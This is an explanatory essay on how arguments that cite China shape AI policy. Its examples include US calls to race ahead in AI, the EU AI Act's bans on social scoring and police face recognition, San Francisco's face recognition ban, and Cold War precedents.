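# Authoritarian rivals in arguments for speeding up and for limiting AI

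## The two arguments and what each assumes

On 17 March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, said that the United States "must win the AI race against China" and that winning requires limits on how its own Department of Defense uses AI. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the bill she introduced that day would bar the department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization, using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and using AI for mass domestic surveillance (monitoring a country's own population at scale without individual suspicion).

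Politicians, companies and think tanks in democracies often defend domestic AI policies by contrasting their own society with an authoritarian rival, nearly always China. This authoritarian contrast argument can support opposite policies. In the race argument, a democracy has to build AI faster and with fewer rules, or the rival will win and spread its values. In the resemblance argument, a democracy has to limit certain uses of AI, or it will become like the rival. Slotkin's sentence makes a combined argument, in which a democracy must beat the rival and also accept limits, either because they help it win or because victory would not be worth having without them.

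### China and the United States at the end of 2026

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. No other party may compete with it for power, and the courts, the police and the main news media answer to it. In an opinion piece that Fox News ran in April 2026, the writer put the number of surveillance cameras in China above 200 million, many with facial recognition and connected to police networks, but gave no source for the count. The writer also cited Human Rights Watch on Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghur Muslims live. Software there flagged people for detention because it predicted they might commit crimes, not because they had committed any.

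Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In China, dozens of companies have competitive models, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. They include DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery giant Meituan. Chinese developers also lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

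The American lead over China in AI, measured by each country's best models, is a matter of months. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

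Other measures make China look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. These gaps may be about the same size as those measured in months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a top model of December 2025, scored about 152 on that index, so 8 points is roughly 5 percent of its score. That sounds like parity, but it is also about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

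The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the task. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public text ranking and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks before, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found the same model significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The gap may also widen soon. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newest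 American export controls, government limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines, threaten its access to that computing.

### The race argument

Written out in full, the race argument has four premises:

1. The rival is close behind.
2. Leadership in AI brings lasting power.
3. The rival would use that power for repression.
4. Rules at home slow our own developers materially.

So, the argument concludes, we should loosen the rules.

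People who make this argument rarely state all its assumptions. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, proposed waiting until something bad happened before regulating AI, and added, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Mark Zuckerberg told Congress, at a hearing on data privacy, that American companies needed room to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete*, a newsletter essay from about 2023 that argues against this reasoning, quotes both men. Both go straight from China being a close competitor to how AI should be regulated, without mentioning the power AI might give China or the repression it might enable.

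There is good evidence that China is close to the AI frontier. Gul argues that China has so many developers that one or two companies can make serious mistakes without taking the country off the frontier. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained without any Nvidia hardware. By the end of that month the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a chip shortage would keep China at a safe distance.

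The evidence of repression is strongest inside China, in Xinjiang, and weaker abroad. The Fox News writer warned that China exports its "model of control" across Asia, Africa and Latin America, but those governments chose to buy the equipment, and selling cameras to a willing police force falls short of ruling the world through AI.

The premise that leading in AI brings lasting power is the hardest to test. Xi Jinping told the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo in 2025 that AI is a "strategic technology", so Beijing evidently believes something similar. American developers have held the frontier since 2023, but on Epoch AI's figures they have never been more than 14 months ahead, and their lead has not so far grown steadily. Defenders of the race argument have to hold that the payoff comes later, once AI can speed up its own development so much that a few months become decisive. That may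 well be right, and it would make even a small lead matter a great deal.

But the argument depends most on the claim about rules. Someone could grant everything else and conclude that the country instead needs more chips, more electricity or tighter export controls. Loosening a rule helps only if that rule causes delay. Suppose the lead is seven months. The phrase "regulation slows us down" covers both a testing requirement that delays a release by two weeks, about a fifteenth of the lead, and a licensing process that takes a year, which is longer than the whole lead.

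Some rules may even speed up AI development. Navigating AI Risks gives the example of credit cards. In 1974 Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud, and the payment networks, which could no longer pass on the losses, built one of the first commercial applications of neural networks to detect it. The essay's other main claim, that the American lead was large enough to absorb some delay, has held up poorly, since it dates from when the best Chinese alternative to ChatGPT was, in the essay's words, "simply subpar". Schmidt's picture of an unregulated China was also doubtful, because by 2022 Beijing already required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms.

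### The resemblance argument

The argument for limiting AI starts from how the rival uses it. The premises are that this use is what makes the rival oppressive and that we could drift into the same use. The conclusion is that we should forbid that use in our own country.

Xinjiang is again the best evidence, because detaining people on a prediction violates the principles of any legal system that punishes acts. The case for drift is harder to make. One of the better attempts comes from the Fox News writer, whose support for a faster AI race gives the warning some weight. The writer praised the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project and President Trump's order against state AI rules, then warned that the same systems could turn inward through "thousands of small decisions made in the name of speed". In that account, one agency automates a benefits decision and another links two databases,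 each for a sensible reason, and a police state can develop without anyone deciding to build it.

The argument for limits depends most on the claim that certain uses of AI are what make a rival oppressive. Software flags a name, but police make the arrest and no independent court reverses it. A critic can reply that the oppression comes from the party's monopoly on power, and that a country with warrants, judges and elections could run similar software without much harm. If so, the remedy is better procedure, and a ban would give up a useful tool. The strongest answer is that some uses weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. Following one suspect used to take a team of officers, which limited how many people the police could follow. Once a few officers can follow a whole city, people who know it may stay away from demonstrations or stop talking to reporters, and democracies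 rely on both to correct their own police.

Errors about China do less damage to the argument for limiting AI than to the race argument. The race is no longer urgent if Chinese developers turn out to be years behind, but mass surveillance is still a bad idea at home even if Chinese surveillance turns out to be cruder than its critics believe. Slotkin's office based the surveillance part of her bill on the US Constitution and domestic law, without any comparison to China. But when the argument relies on that comparison, a harmful practice with no Chinese counterpart goes unnoticed, and an official can defend almost any programme by showing that Beijing's is worse.

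### Holding both at once

The two arguments can both be true. The argument for speeding up is about how capable a country's AI is and how widely its companies and armed forces use it, while the argument for limits is about particular uses that would make the country resemble its authoritarian rivals. For example, a country could ban detaining people based on AI predictions without reducing the number of chips its laboratories have.

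Politicians combine the two with varying degrees of care. Chuck Schumer, then planning AI legislation in the Senate, said "We don't want to let China get ahead of us" and that there must also be safety and protection, but he did not say how the two goals are related. Slotkin made the stronger claim that limits are a means of winning, though she gave no reason for it. Navigating AI Risks supports that claim by arguing that people and companies will not widely adopt AI until they trust it, and that a single disaster can set back a whole industry, as Fukushima did to nuclear power in Japan. Whether limits help a country win is a factual question, and the claim could prove false for any given rule. The Fox News writer instead asked Congress to act so that "what we preserve is worth winning". This argument holds even if limits weaken the country's position in the race, but anyone making it has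 to say how much of the lead they would give up, and the writer did not.

The two arguments conflict when the AI capability meant to win the race is one that the limits would forbid. Zuckerberg's example of a field where America must not fall behind was facial recognition, the technology that critics of China point to first. Some limits in Slotkin's bill create this conflict more than others. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would probably put the United States at little disadvantage against China. Requiring a human to authorize lethal strikes could be a serious disadvantage if Chinese weapons do not wait for authorization. And officials hunting Chinese spies could plausibly claim that the surveillance the bill forbids is the tool they most need. In these harder cases, "win, and keep our values" does not resolve the conflict, because the dispute is over which goal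 to compromise.

### The Cold War precedent

American officials had a version of this dispute over the Soviet Union. In February 1946 Stalin gave a speech that treated the wartime alliance as over, and the State Department asked George Kennan, its chargé d'affaires in Moscow, to explain it (Council on Foreign Relations, *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*). In his reply, known as the Long Telegram, Kennan (1946) described a fanatical adversary that would never accept permanent coexistence with the United States. He also judged it "by far the weaker force" and thought the problem could be solved without general war. He wrote that much depended on the health of American society, and that every brave measure to solve its internal problems was a victory over Moscow. He ended by warning that the greatest danger in coping with Soviet communism was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like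 those with whom we are coping". This is a combined argument, and Kennan gave the reason that Slotkin left out, which is that repairing one's own society was a way to win because Soviet communism fed on the weaknesses of others.

Four years later Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as head of the department's policy planning staff, cited the same adversary to argue for a military build-up. Nitze (1950), in *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*, better known as the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. He called existing programmes "dangerously inadequate" and proposed "a rapid and sustained build-up" of political, economic and military strength. The reasoning is close to that of the modern race argument, though Nitze wanted more public spending and its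 proponents today mostly want government to step back. Nitze recognised the danger that a free society might come to resemble its adversary, and wrote that such a society "is limited in its choice of means". But a few paragraphs later, NSC 68 holds that steps taken to frustrate the Kremlin, even "covert" or "violent" ones, cannot endanger the integrity of the American system, provided they are not excessive or misdirected. That proviso was the passage's only safeguard against what Kennan had called the greatest danger, and the officials taking the measures would judge what was excessive.

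Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said the purpose of Nitze's paper was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the paper seemed likely to be discarded until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and President Truman's advisers held Moscow responsible. Truman signed it in September. The administration had requested less than $13 billion for the armed services that spring, and in 1951 the figure passed $60 billion. Milestone Documents' *George Kennan* describes how Kennan could not stop his policy of containing the Soviet Union from becoming almost entirely military, and treats the employment purges of the Red Scare as the imitation of the Soviet Union he had warned against. His own writing may have contributed. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he later reread his telegram "with horrified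 amusement" and thought much of it read like a primer from an alarmed congressional committee, written to rouse citizens against a communist conspiracy.

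## Bans on social scoring and face recognition

The European Union wrote the resemblance argument into law with the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans a short list of AI practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves most other uses alone. The bans, listed in Article 5, took effect on 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse for it.

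### China in the drafting of the ban

The Act does not mention China. The most direct evidence that lawmakers had it in mind is a June 2023 statement by Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market. He gave social scoring as his example of a risky use of AI, said "China uses it to control individuals", and presented the ban as Europe's answer. The Brussels legal scholar Nathan Genicot quotes the statement in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025) and concludes that the EU openly acknowledged that China's example inspired the ban.

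The wording of the first draft also suggests a link to China. The draft, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, would have forbidden public authorities to use AI to score people's "trustworthiness", and most Europeans pictured China's Social Credit System as a state grading the moral trustworthiness of its citizens. In 2019 an expert group that the Commission had set up warned against "normative citizen scoring", by which it meant a general assessment of someone's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity". The group distinguished this from scoring within a single domain, which it noted was already common.

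Other EU bodies named China outright. In August 2021 the European Parliament released a commissioned study of biometric recognition that cited China's "social credit score system" when it discussed AI-driven mass surveillance, according to Pingen (2021), in *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*. A month later the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, published *AI in Europe*, a summary of its opinion on the draft. It warned that social scoring could gain ground in Europe "as it is doing in China", where the government could deny people public services.

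The evidence from Parliament itself is thinner. In October 2021 its members passed a non-binding resolution on AI in policing, and JURIST's *European Parliament adopts resolution to ban biometric identification and mass surveillance* (2021) gives the Chinese system as the example of the scoring that worried them. Petar Vitanov, the member JURIST quotes, spoke about discrimination and unconditional rights and did not mention China. In February 2023 the two members steering the bill through Parliament extended the ban to private companies. Luca Bertuzzi, the journalist who reported the change, called social scoring "a pervasive population control system employed in parts of China". That description was his own, and it fits the amendment poorly because the private scorers in Europe are mostly lenders, insurers and employers.

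### What the Social Credit System is

China's government announced the Social Credit System in 2014. According to researchers who study it, the system mostly concerns companies. Agencies record whether firms comply with regulations, share the records with one another and coordinate penalties. Banks can use the same records to judge borrowers, such as small farm businesses, that have few assets and little conventional credit history. In the version familiar from Western news reports, the state instead watches each citizen, reduces everything they do to one number, and uses that number to decide what they may have.

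Some local governments have also tried voluntary scoring schemes for residents. A good score can bring cheaper bus fares and park tickets, a waived library deposit, or visits from community workers to elderly people. Genicot describes a scheme proposed by the city of Changsha, in which residents would gain points by volunteering with the Communist Youth League, giving blood or donating to the Chinese Red Cross, and lose them for traffic violations, criminal convictions or failing to pay their employees.

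The part of China's social credit system that hurts individuals most is a court blacklist of people who evade judgments in bad faith. People on it may not fly, ride the fastest trains, book rooms in luxury hotels or pay for their children to attend costly private schools. Reports that Beijing universities rejected students because a parent was on the list are false.

China has no national score for citizens. Researchers disagree about whether Beijing ever wanted one. Genicot describes the 2014 plan as a project to rate every citizen, while some specialists in Chinese law say the national government never considered this. Since 2021 a national credit centre has published yearly catalogues of the data that agencies may use for public credit assessment and the rewards and punishments that may follow, which moves the system further from an all-purpose score.

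Even with this correction, the system does some harm. The blacklist affects debtors' children, and a city that awards points for volunteering with the ruling party's youth wing is grading civic virtue, if only on a small scale. The correction also doesn't apply to Xinjiang, where police used separate software to flag people for detention. European lawmakers were right that the Chinese state uses software to repress people, but they misidentified the software.

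Article 5(1)(d), the provision closest to the evidence from Xinjiang, bans AI that uses only a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include this ban.

China's reaction to a similar rule shows how badly the social scoring label fitted. On 25 November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. It opposes using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". UNESCO's spokeswoman for the text, Gabriela Ramos, named no country, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, but Germany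 and Italy had proposed the social scoring language with China in view. China signed anyway, and English-language media scoffed at the irony, as Trivium China's *Isn’t it AIronic* (2021) recounts. A more likely explanation is that Chinese officials did not think "social scoring" described anything they ran. "Mass surveillance" is harder to square with what China does, and there it probably helped that the text was unenforceable.

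### From the draft to the law

EU governments and the Parliament changed the ban considerably between 2021 and 2024. The comparison below is between the Commission's draft and the adopted text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose and guides courts in interpreting it.

| | Draft of 2021 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not score | Public authorities, or others on their behalf | Anyone, public or private |
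| What the score rates | The "trustworthiness" of people | People or groups, in any respect |
| Basis of the score | Social behaviour; known or predicted characteristics | Social behaviour; known, inferred or predicted characteristics |
| Harm required | Bad treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to the behaviour | The same |
| Recital | Concerns scoring "for general purpose" | Protects lawful evaluation "for a specific purpose" |

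Europe's data protection authorities proposed extending the ban to private scorers, the EESC asked for this in its 2021 opinion, and national governments accepted it in November 2022, before Parliament did. The reason for removing "trustworthiness" is less clear. Lawmakers may have found the word too narrow and too vague for the scoring they wanted to cover. They may also have begun to realise that the Chinese system they had written the draft against did not exist in that form. Both could be true, and no public statement settles the matter.

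The ban no longer mentions "trustworthiness", a vague word that had nevertheless confined it to judgments of character. The remaining phrase, "social behaviour", covers almost everything people do. The examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, include volunteering, attending cultural events, paying debts and obeying traffic rules.

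Nearly any score now fits the definition, so the harm requirement has to separate forbidden scores from lawful ones. The Commission repeatedly calls for "case-by-case" assessment of whether a context is unrelated or a penalty disproportionate. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same instruction and notes that the guidelines are not binding.

Some of the Commission's examples still describe the imagined version of China. In one, a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness and takes benefits away from those who volunteer too little, put their rubbish out on the wrong day or return library books late. In the real Chinese schemes, a good score could exempt a resident from the library deposit. In another example, a government rates citizens on their friendships, shopping and online activity, and low scorers struggle to travel, rent a flat or find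 a job. But most of the other examples involve institutions familiar in Europe, including tax offices, welfare agencies, insurers and credit bureaus.

### A German credit score under Article 5

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, estimates how likely each person is to repay a loan and sells that estimate to banks. After a lender refused one woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it held about her. It told her that her score was 85.96 percent, described its method in general terms and withheld the rest as a business secret. She sued under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself could be such a decision, because a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

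The AI Act was not yet law, so the court did not consider it. Under Article 5(1)(c), the same score would be illegal only if it met three conditions:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
3. The score leads to worse treatment, and that treatment either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

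Whether SCHUFA meets the first condition depends on its method, since older statistical scoring may not count as AI. The second is easy to meet, because a record of payments and defaults is information about a person collected over years. The third concerns worse treatment, and a refused loan clearly counts. It does not matter that SCHUFA made the score and a bank refused the loan, a point the Commission took from the court's judgment.

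The remaining question is whether the context is unrelated or the penalty excessive. A bank that uses a history of repaid and unpaid debts to decide on a loan is using related data, so the ordinary SCHUFA score is lawful. An employer that buys the same score to choose between job applicants may be breaking the law, because hiring is unrelated to the debts behind the score. Some newer credit models use the hour at which someone applied online or their activity on social networks, and Genicot asks whether such data is related to credit at all.

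The test of proportion is poorly suited to credit scoring. It asks whether the treatment is out of proportion to the "gravity" of someone's behaviour, which makes sense for a scheme that deducts points for bad conduct, the kind the drafters thought they were banning. A credit model uses whatever predicts default, whether or not it reflects bad conduct. If a bank turns someone down because their phone contacts include people who failed to repay, there is no misbehaviour to weigh. Genicot expects the bank to reply that the variable really does predict default and is only one of many. The question would then be whether a lender should be allowed to use predictive data of this kind, and the text of Article 5 gives a court little help with that.

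The result is clearer in a Commission example about welfare fraud, modelled on a Dutch scandal. A tax authority rates parents for childcare-benefit fraud using low income and dual nationality, stops their payments and demands the money back, driving many families into debt. The ban applies because both forms of harm are present. If the agency instead used only lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit, it could still score claimants for fraud.

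### Whether the ban protects anyone

Arguably, the ban misses the scoring Europeans already live with. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists credit checks, insurance risk scores and fraud detection among the practices that stay legal, provided they use relevant data and proportionate safeguards. The Commission also places police scoring outside the ban in many cases, even when officers combine data on people's social behaviour from several contexts, so long as the data is relevant to crime and the consequences are proportionate. Such police scoring is closer to what most people fear from a surveillance state than penalties for minor lapses such as overdue library books.

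In 2021 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) wanted private social scoring banned so that, for instance, nobody could use it to decide who gets a loan or a mortgage. When negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, the Committee welcomed its ban on social scoring "irrespective of who performs it" (EESC, *AI Act*). Yet the Act classes AI credit scoring as high-risk, which permits it under conditions. Lenders do not have to meet those conditions yet, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

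The Committee had also proposed a more useful test. Catelijne Muller, who drafted its opinion, wanted lawmakers to ban scoring when the information behind a score is "not reasonably relevant or proportionate". This test describes the abuse directly and doesn't depend on any view of China. It is also close to the test in the Commission's current guidelines.

Genicot draws the opposite conclusion from the same vague wording. He argues that a score becomes "social" through its use, so a regulator can act against a score that was lawful when it was designed. In the United States, Canada and Britain, landlords, employers and car insurers have used credit scores that agencies built for banks. Article 5 could stop that practice from spreading in the EU. It also goes further than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which does not apply where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises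 it or the person consents. The social scoring ban has no such exceptions, and it applies even if the score is not the only cause of the harm. The Commission adds that the companies and agencies involved must show that their scoring is legitimate when inspectors ask.

Genicot has the better case on the text. The Commission agrees with him, but this is weaker support than it looks, because he sent its staff a draft of his article in August 2024 and some of his sentences went into the guidelines. Under his reading, though, a welfare office that wants to know whether its new system is legal has to guess how a regulator will judge relatedness and proportion, and two regulators may judge differently. Several of the Commission's examples of forbidden scoring also resemble schemes that other laws had already ended. A Dutch court ruled a government fraud-detection system called SyRI unlawful in 2020,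 and Poland dropped its scoring of unemployed people after a finding that it was unconstitutional. In such cases, the ban would mainly help by stopping a system before anyone has used it, since it also forbids putting one on the market.

One European rule on scoring people grew out of a European system. In 1970 France's health ministry designed GAMIN, which used medical certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation to flag children at risk of disability. Flagged children could be sent to compulsory special education, and children from the poorest families were more likely to be flagged. Public anger at GAMIN helped produce a 1978 French law that prohibited basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on automated processing alone. EU legislators carried that rule into a 1995 directive and then into the GDPR, and the EU's Court of Justice applied it in the SCHUFA case in 2023.

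The French lawmakers knew what GAMIN did and whom it hurt, so they could forbid the step that caused the harm, which was letting a machine decide alone. The 2021 draft was based on an impression of a foreign system. A limit defined by a foreign example is only as exact as the lawmakers' understanding of that example. Their understanding proved wrong, and courts and regulators had to work out what the ban was for.

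### Live face recognition in Europe

According to Genicot, legislators argued much less over social scoring than over live face recognition by the police. A likely reason is that nobody in Europe wanted to defend a scheme they associated with Beijing, while police forces wanted face recognition.

Opponents of the cameras used the China comparison too. In February 2022 the Greens in the European Parliament presented a study of biometric surveillance in democracies, with cases from France, Britain and Romania. Announcing it, Patrick Breyer, one of their members, noted that the Winter Olympics were about to open in Beijing amid human rights concerns, then turned to surveillance plans for the 2024 Games in Paris. In its opinion, the EESC (2021) asked for a ban on automated biometric recognition in public and private spaces, with exceptions such as confirming someone's identity in certain cases.

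The law they got bans police from identifying people in real time in public places, with exceptions. Police may do so only to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The draft set that threshold at three years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, officers may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if refused they must stop and delete the data. The draft set no deadline for the request. Each country decides whether to allow any of these uses.

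These rules can be loose, and a critic may think the four-year threshold is too low, but a police officer can read them and know what they forbid. The rules are detailed because the negotiators were arguing about European police forces and knew what those forces wanted.

### San Francisco's ban

San Francisco restricted face recognition before the EU did. On 14 May 2019 its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 1 to forbid the police and other city departments to use it, according to KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). It was the first American city to do so. The ordinance also required departments to write policies for their other surveillance tools and get the board's approval for them. It did not apply to businesses, private individuals or federal agencies, which handle most security at the city's airport.

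The sponsor, Aaron Peskin, contrasted the city with an authoritarian society but did not name one. "We can have good policing without being a police state," he said, and spoke of "Big Brother technology". The coalition behind the ordinance did not mention China either. Its statement, in the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy" and warned of discriminatory policing and of people falling into the hands of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. A lawyer for the group described people unable to protest or sit in a popular park without the city tracking who they were. Other supporters pointed to the technology's mistakes, which studies had found were far more common for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

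An opponent of San Francisco's face recognition ban brought up China by name. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed think tank in Washington, said critics were silly to compare American surveillance with China's, because the United States has strong constitutional protections and China does not. He added that San Francisco was "more at risk of becoming Cuba than China", since a ban would leave it "frozen in time with outdated technology". *First major US city outlaws police use of facial recognition technology*, published by the conservative site BizPac Review, repeated the joke and suggested that the ban could push the city back to the Middle Ages.

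Castro's point about the Constitution is the usual reply to the resemblance argument, and a serious one, but people can use constitutional protections only if they know what the police are doing. The motor vehicle registry in Massachusetts had used face recognition since 2006, and some police agencies there used it in investigations. A state police lieutenant told reporters that "we tend not to get too involved in publicizing" it. Castro was also rebutting a comparison that Peskin and the coalition had not relied on, since their case was about protest, policing and immigration enforcement in their own city.

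The comparison seems to have made no difference to the vote. The supervisors spent that day's meeting discussing how the new paperwork would burden the police, the transit system and other agencies, and did not debate the ban itself. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor who cast the only vote against, objected to politicising such decisions and worried about the extra work. The police had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, so the ban took away a tool they were not using. A tool is easier to ban when it is not in use, which is an argument for banning it early.

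The supervisors also avoided the EU's difficulty with definitions. Their rule names a technology and the departments that may not use it, so nobody has to judge whether San Francisco resembles an authoritarian state. But the rule is blunt, and Castro objected that it would stop the police from using the software to look for missing elderly people or victims of sex trafficking. The EU later made exceptions for uses of this kind.

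People in China also argued about the ban. Karen Chiu's *San Francisco’s facial recognition ban sparks debate in China* (2019) collected comments from the social network Weibo. One user described getting a text message about a punishment for cycling through a red light in an unfamiliar area, after a camera caught someone who looked a little like them. "The more I think about it, the scarier it seems," the user wrote. Chiu could not confirm the story, but a similar mistake had made news the year before, when a camera identified a well-known businesswoman as a jaywalker because her face was in an advertisement on a passing bus. Many other commenters supported the cameras, and one called them a deterrent to "terrorists and criminals". American supporters of police face recognition were making much the same case. A few comments cannot measure Chinese opinion, but these suggest that people living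 with the system Americans use as a warning disagree about it.

American limits on face recognition and camera networks are still mostly local in 2026. A bipartisan Senate bill pending when San Francisco voted would have restricted businesses but exempted the police, and by 2025 Congress had passed no general law on police use of the technology. Slotkin's surveillance ban would bind only the Defense Department, not city police, immigration officers or private camera owners. In 2019, a San Francisco residents' group wanted to be sure that police could keep using footage from shops and homes without bureaucratic hassle. A city's ban on face recognition by its own officers does not stop federal agents from scanning faces at its airport or shopkeepers from filming its streets.

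## Think-tank reports, lobbying and hearings on the race with China

In Washington, people have mostly used the comparison with China to argue for building AI faster. On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. According to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he called the United States "the preeminent leader" in the field and said this could soon change. He warned that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have implications for national security.

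The witnesses agreed that the country must not fall behind, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) reported that they wanted more research money and more trained experts. The United States then had almost no AI rules to loosen, and Cruz himself said Congress would have to consider what AI meant for privacy.

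### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a year later Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Three members, from NASA, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, had testified at Cruz's hearing. The members also included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business.

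Most of NSCAI's *Final Report*, published on 1 March 2021, argues for a race with China. The commissioners warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They asked the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and its armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, expected "hundreds of billions" in federal spending and dismissed "fears of deficit spending". Like Nitze in 1950, they wanted a public build-up, and fewer rules were a small part of it.

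The same letter calls the contest "a values competition" and describes China's use of AI at home as "a chilling precedent" for anyone who cherishes liberty. The commissioners devoted a chapter to the subject, which NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* summarises. They noted that software can combine scattered records into a "mosaic" of one person's movements and habits, and that private companies hold much of this data. They told the Department of Homeland Security not to single people out at the border by race or religion. They also thought police use of face recognition might be outpacing the rules for it.

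The commissioners gave two reasons for restraint. One was the principle that officials in a democracy have to respect limited government and individual liberty. The other was practical, and similar to the point Navigating AI Risks made about trust. If AI systems fail in unpredictable ways, the commissioners wrote, "operators will not use them, Congress will not fund them", and the public will not support them.

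The commissioners were much more exact about the build-up than about the limits. They gave amounts and dates for their spending targets. On surveillance, they said they would not "draw all of the lines" and that security agencies' ability to use AI "must be preserved". They asked for more transparency, better auditing tools, ways for people to seek redress, and a task force to study the remaining issues, but they did not propose banning any kind of surveillance.

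Groups with different priorities found things to praise in the plan. The digital-rights group CAIDP (2021) welcomed the draft's frequent references to "democratic values". On the day the plan came out, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised it in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) as the "opening salvo" of a national technology strategy.

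The government carried out part of the build-up. The commission had wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, and the department's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, joined the White House, which imposed broad chip export controls in October 2022. The commission's concern for privacy led to much less action. In 2023 researchers still described the United States as an outlier for its lack of federal privacy protections.

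The commission closed in October 2021, and the same month Schmidt founded a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), with the same staff director. In one SCSP scenario, China wins, and countries that rely on its technology become "unwilling to risk crossing Beijing in a global crisis". SCSP also recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI but did not clearly say what those were.

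### Antitrust and privacy

That phrase is one of many examples collected by the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter regulation of large technology companies. According to its 2023 analysis, companies and their lobbyists used the race with China to argue against antitrust law, privacy law and requirements to account for what algorithms do, and to win public money.

The clearest examples concern antitrust. In 2018 a photographer took a picture of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said people worried about the power of American technology companies should realise that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple,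 Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security dangers of four antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter with a similar message. Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

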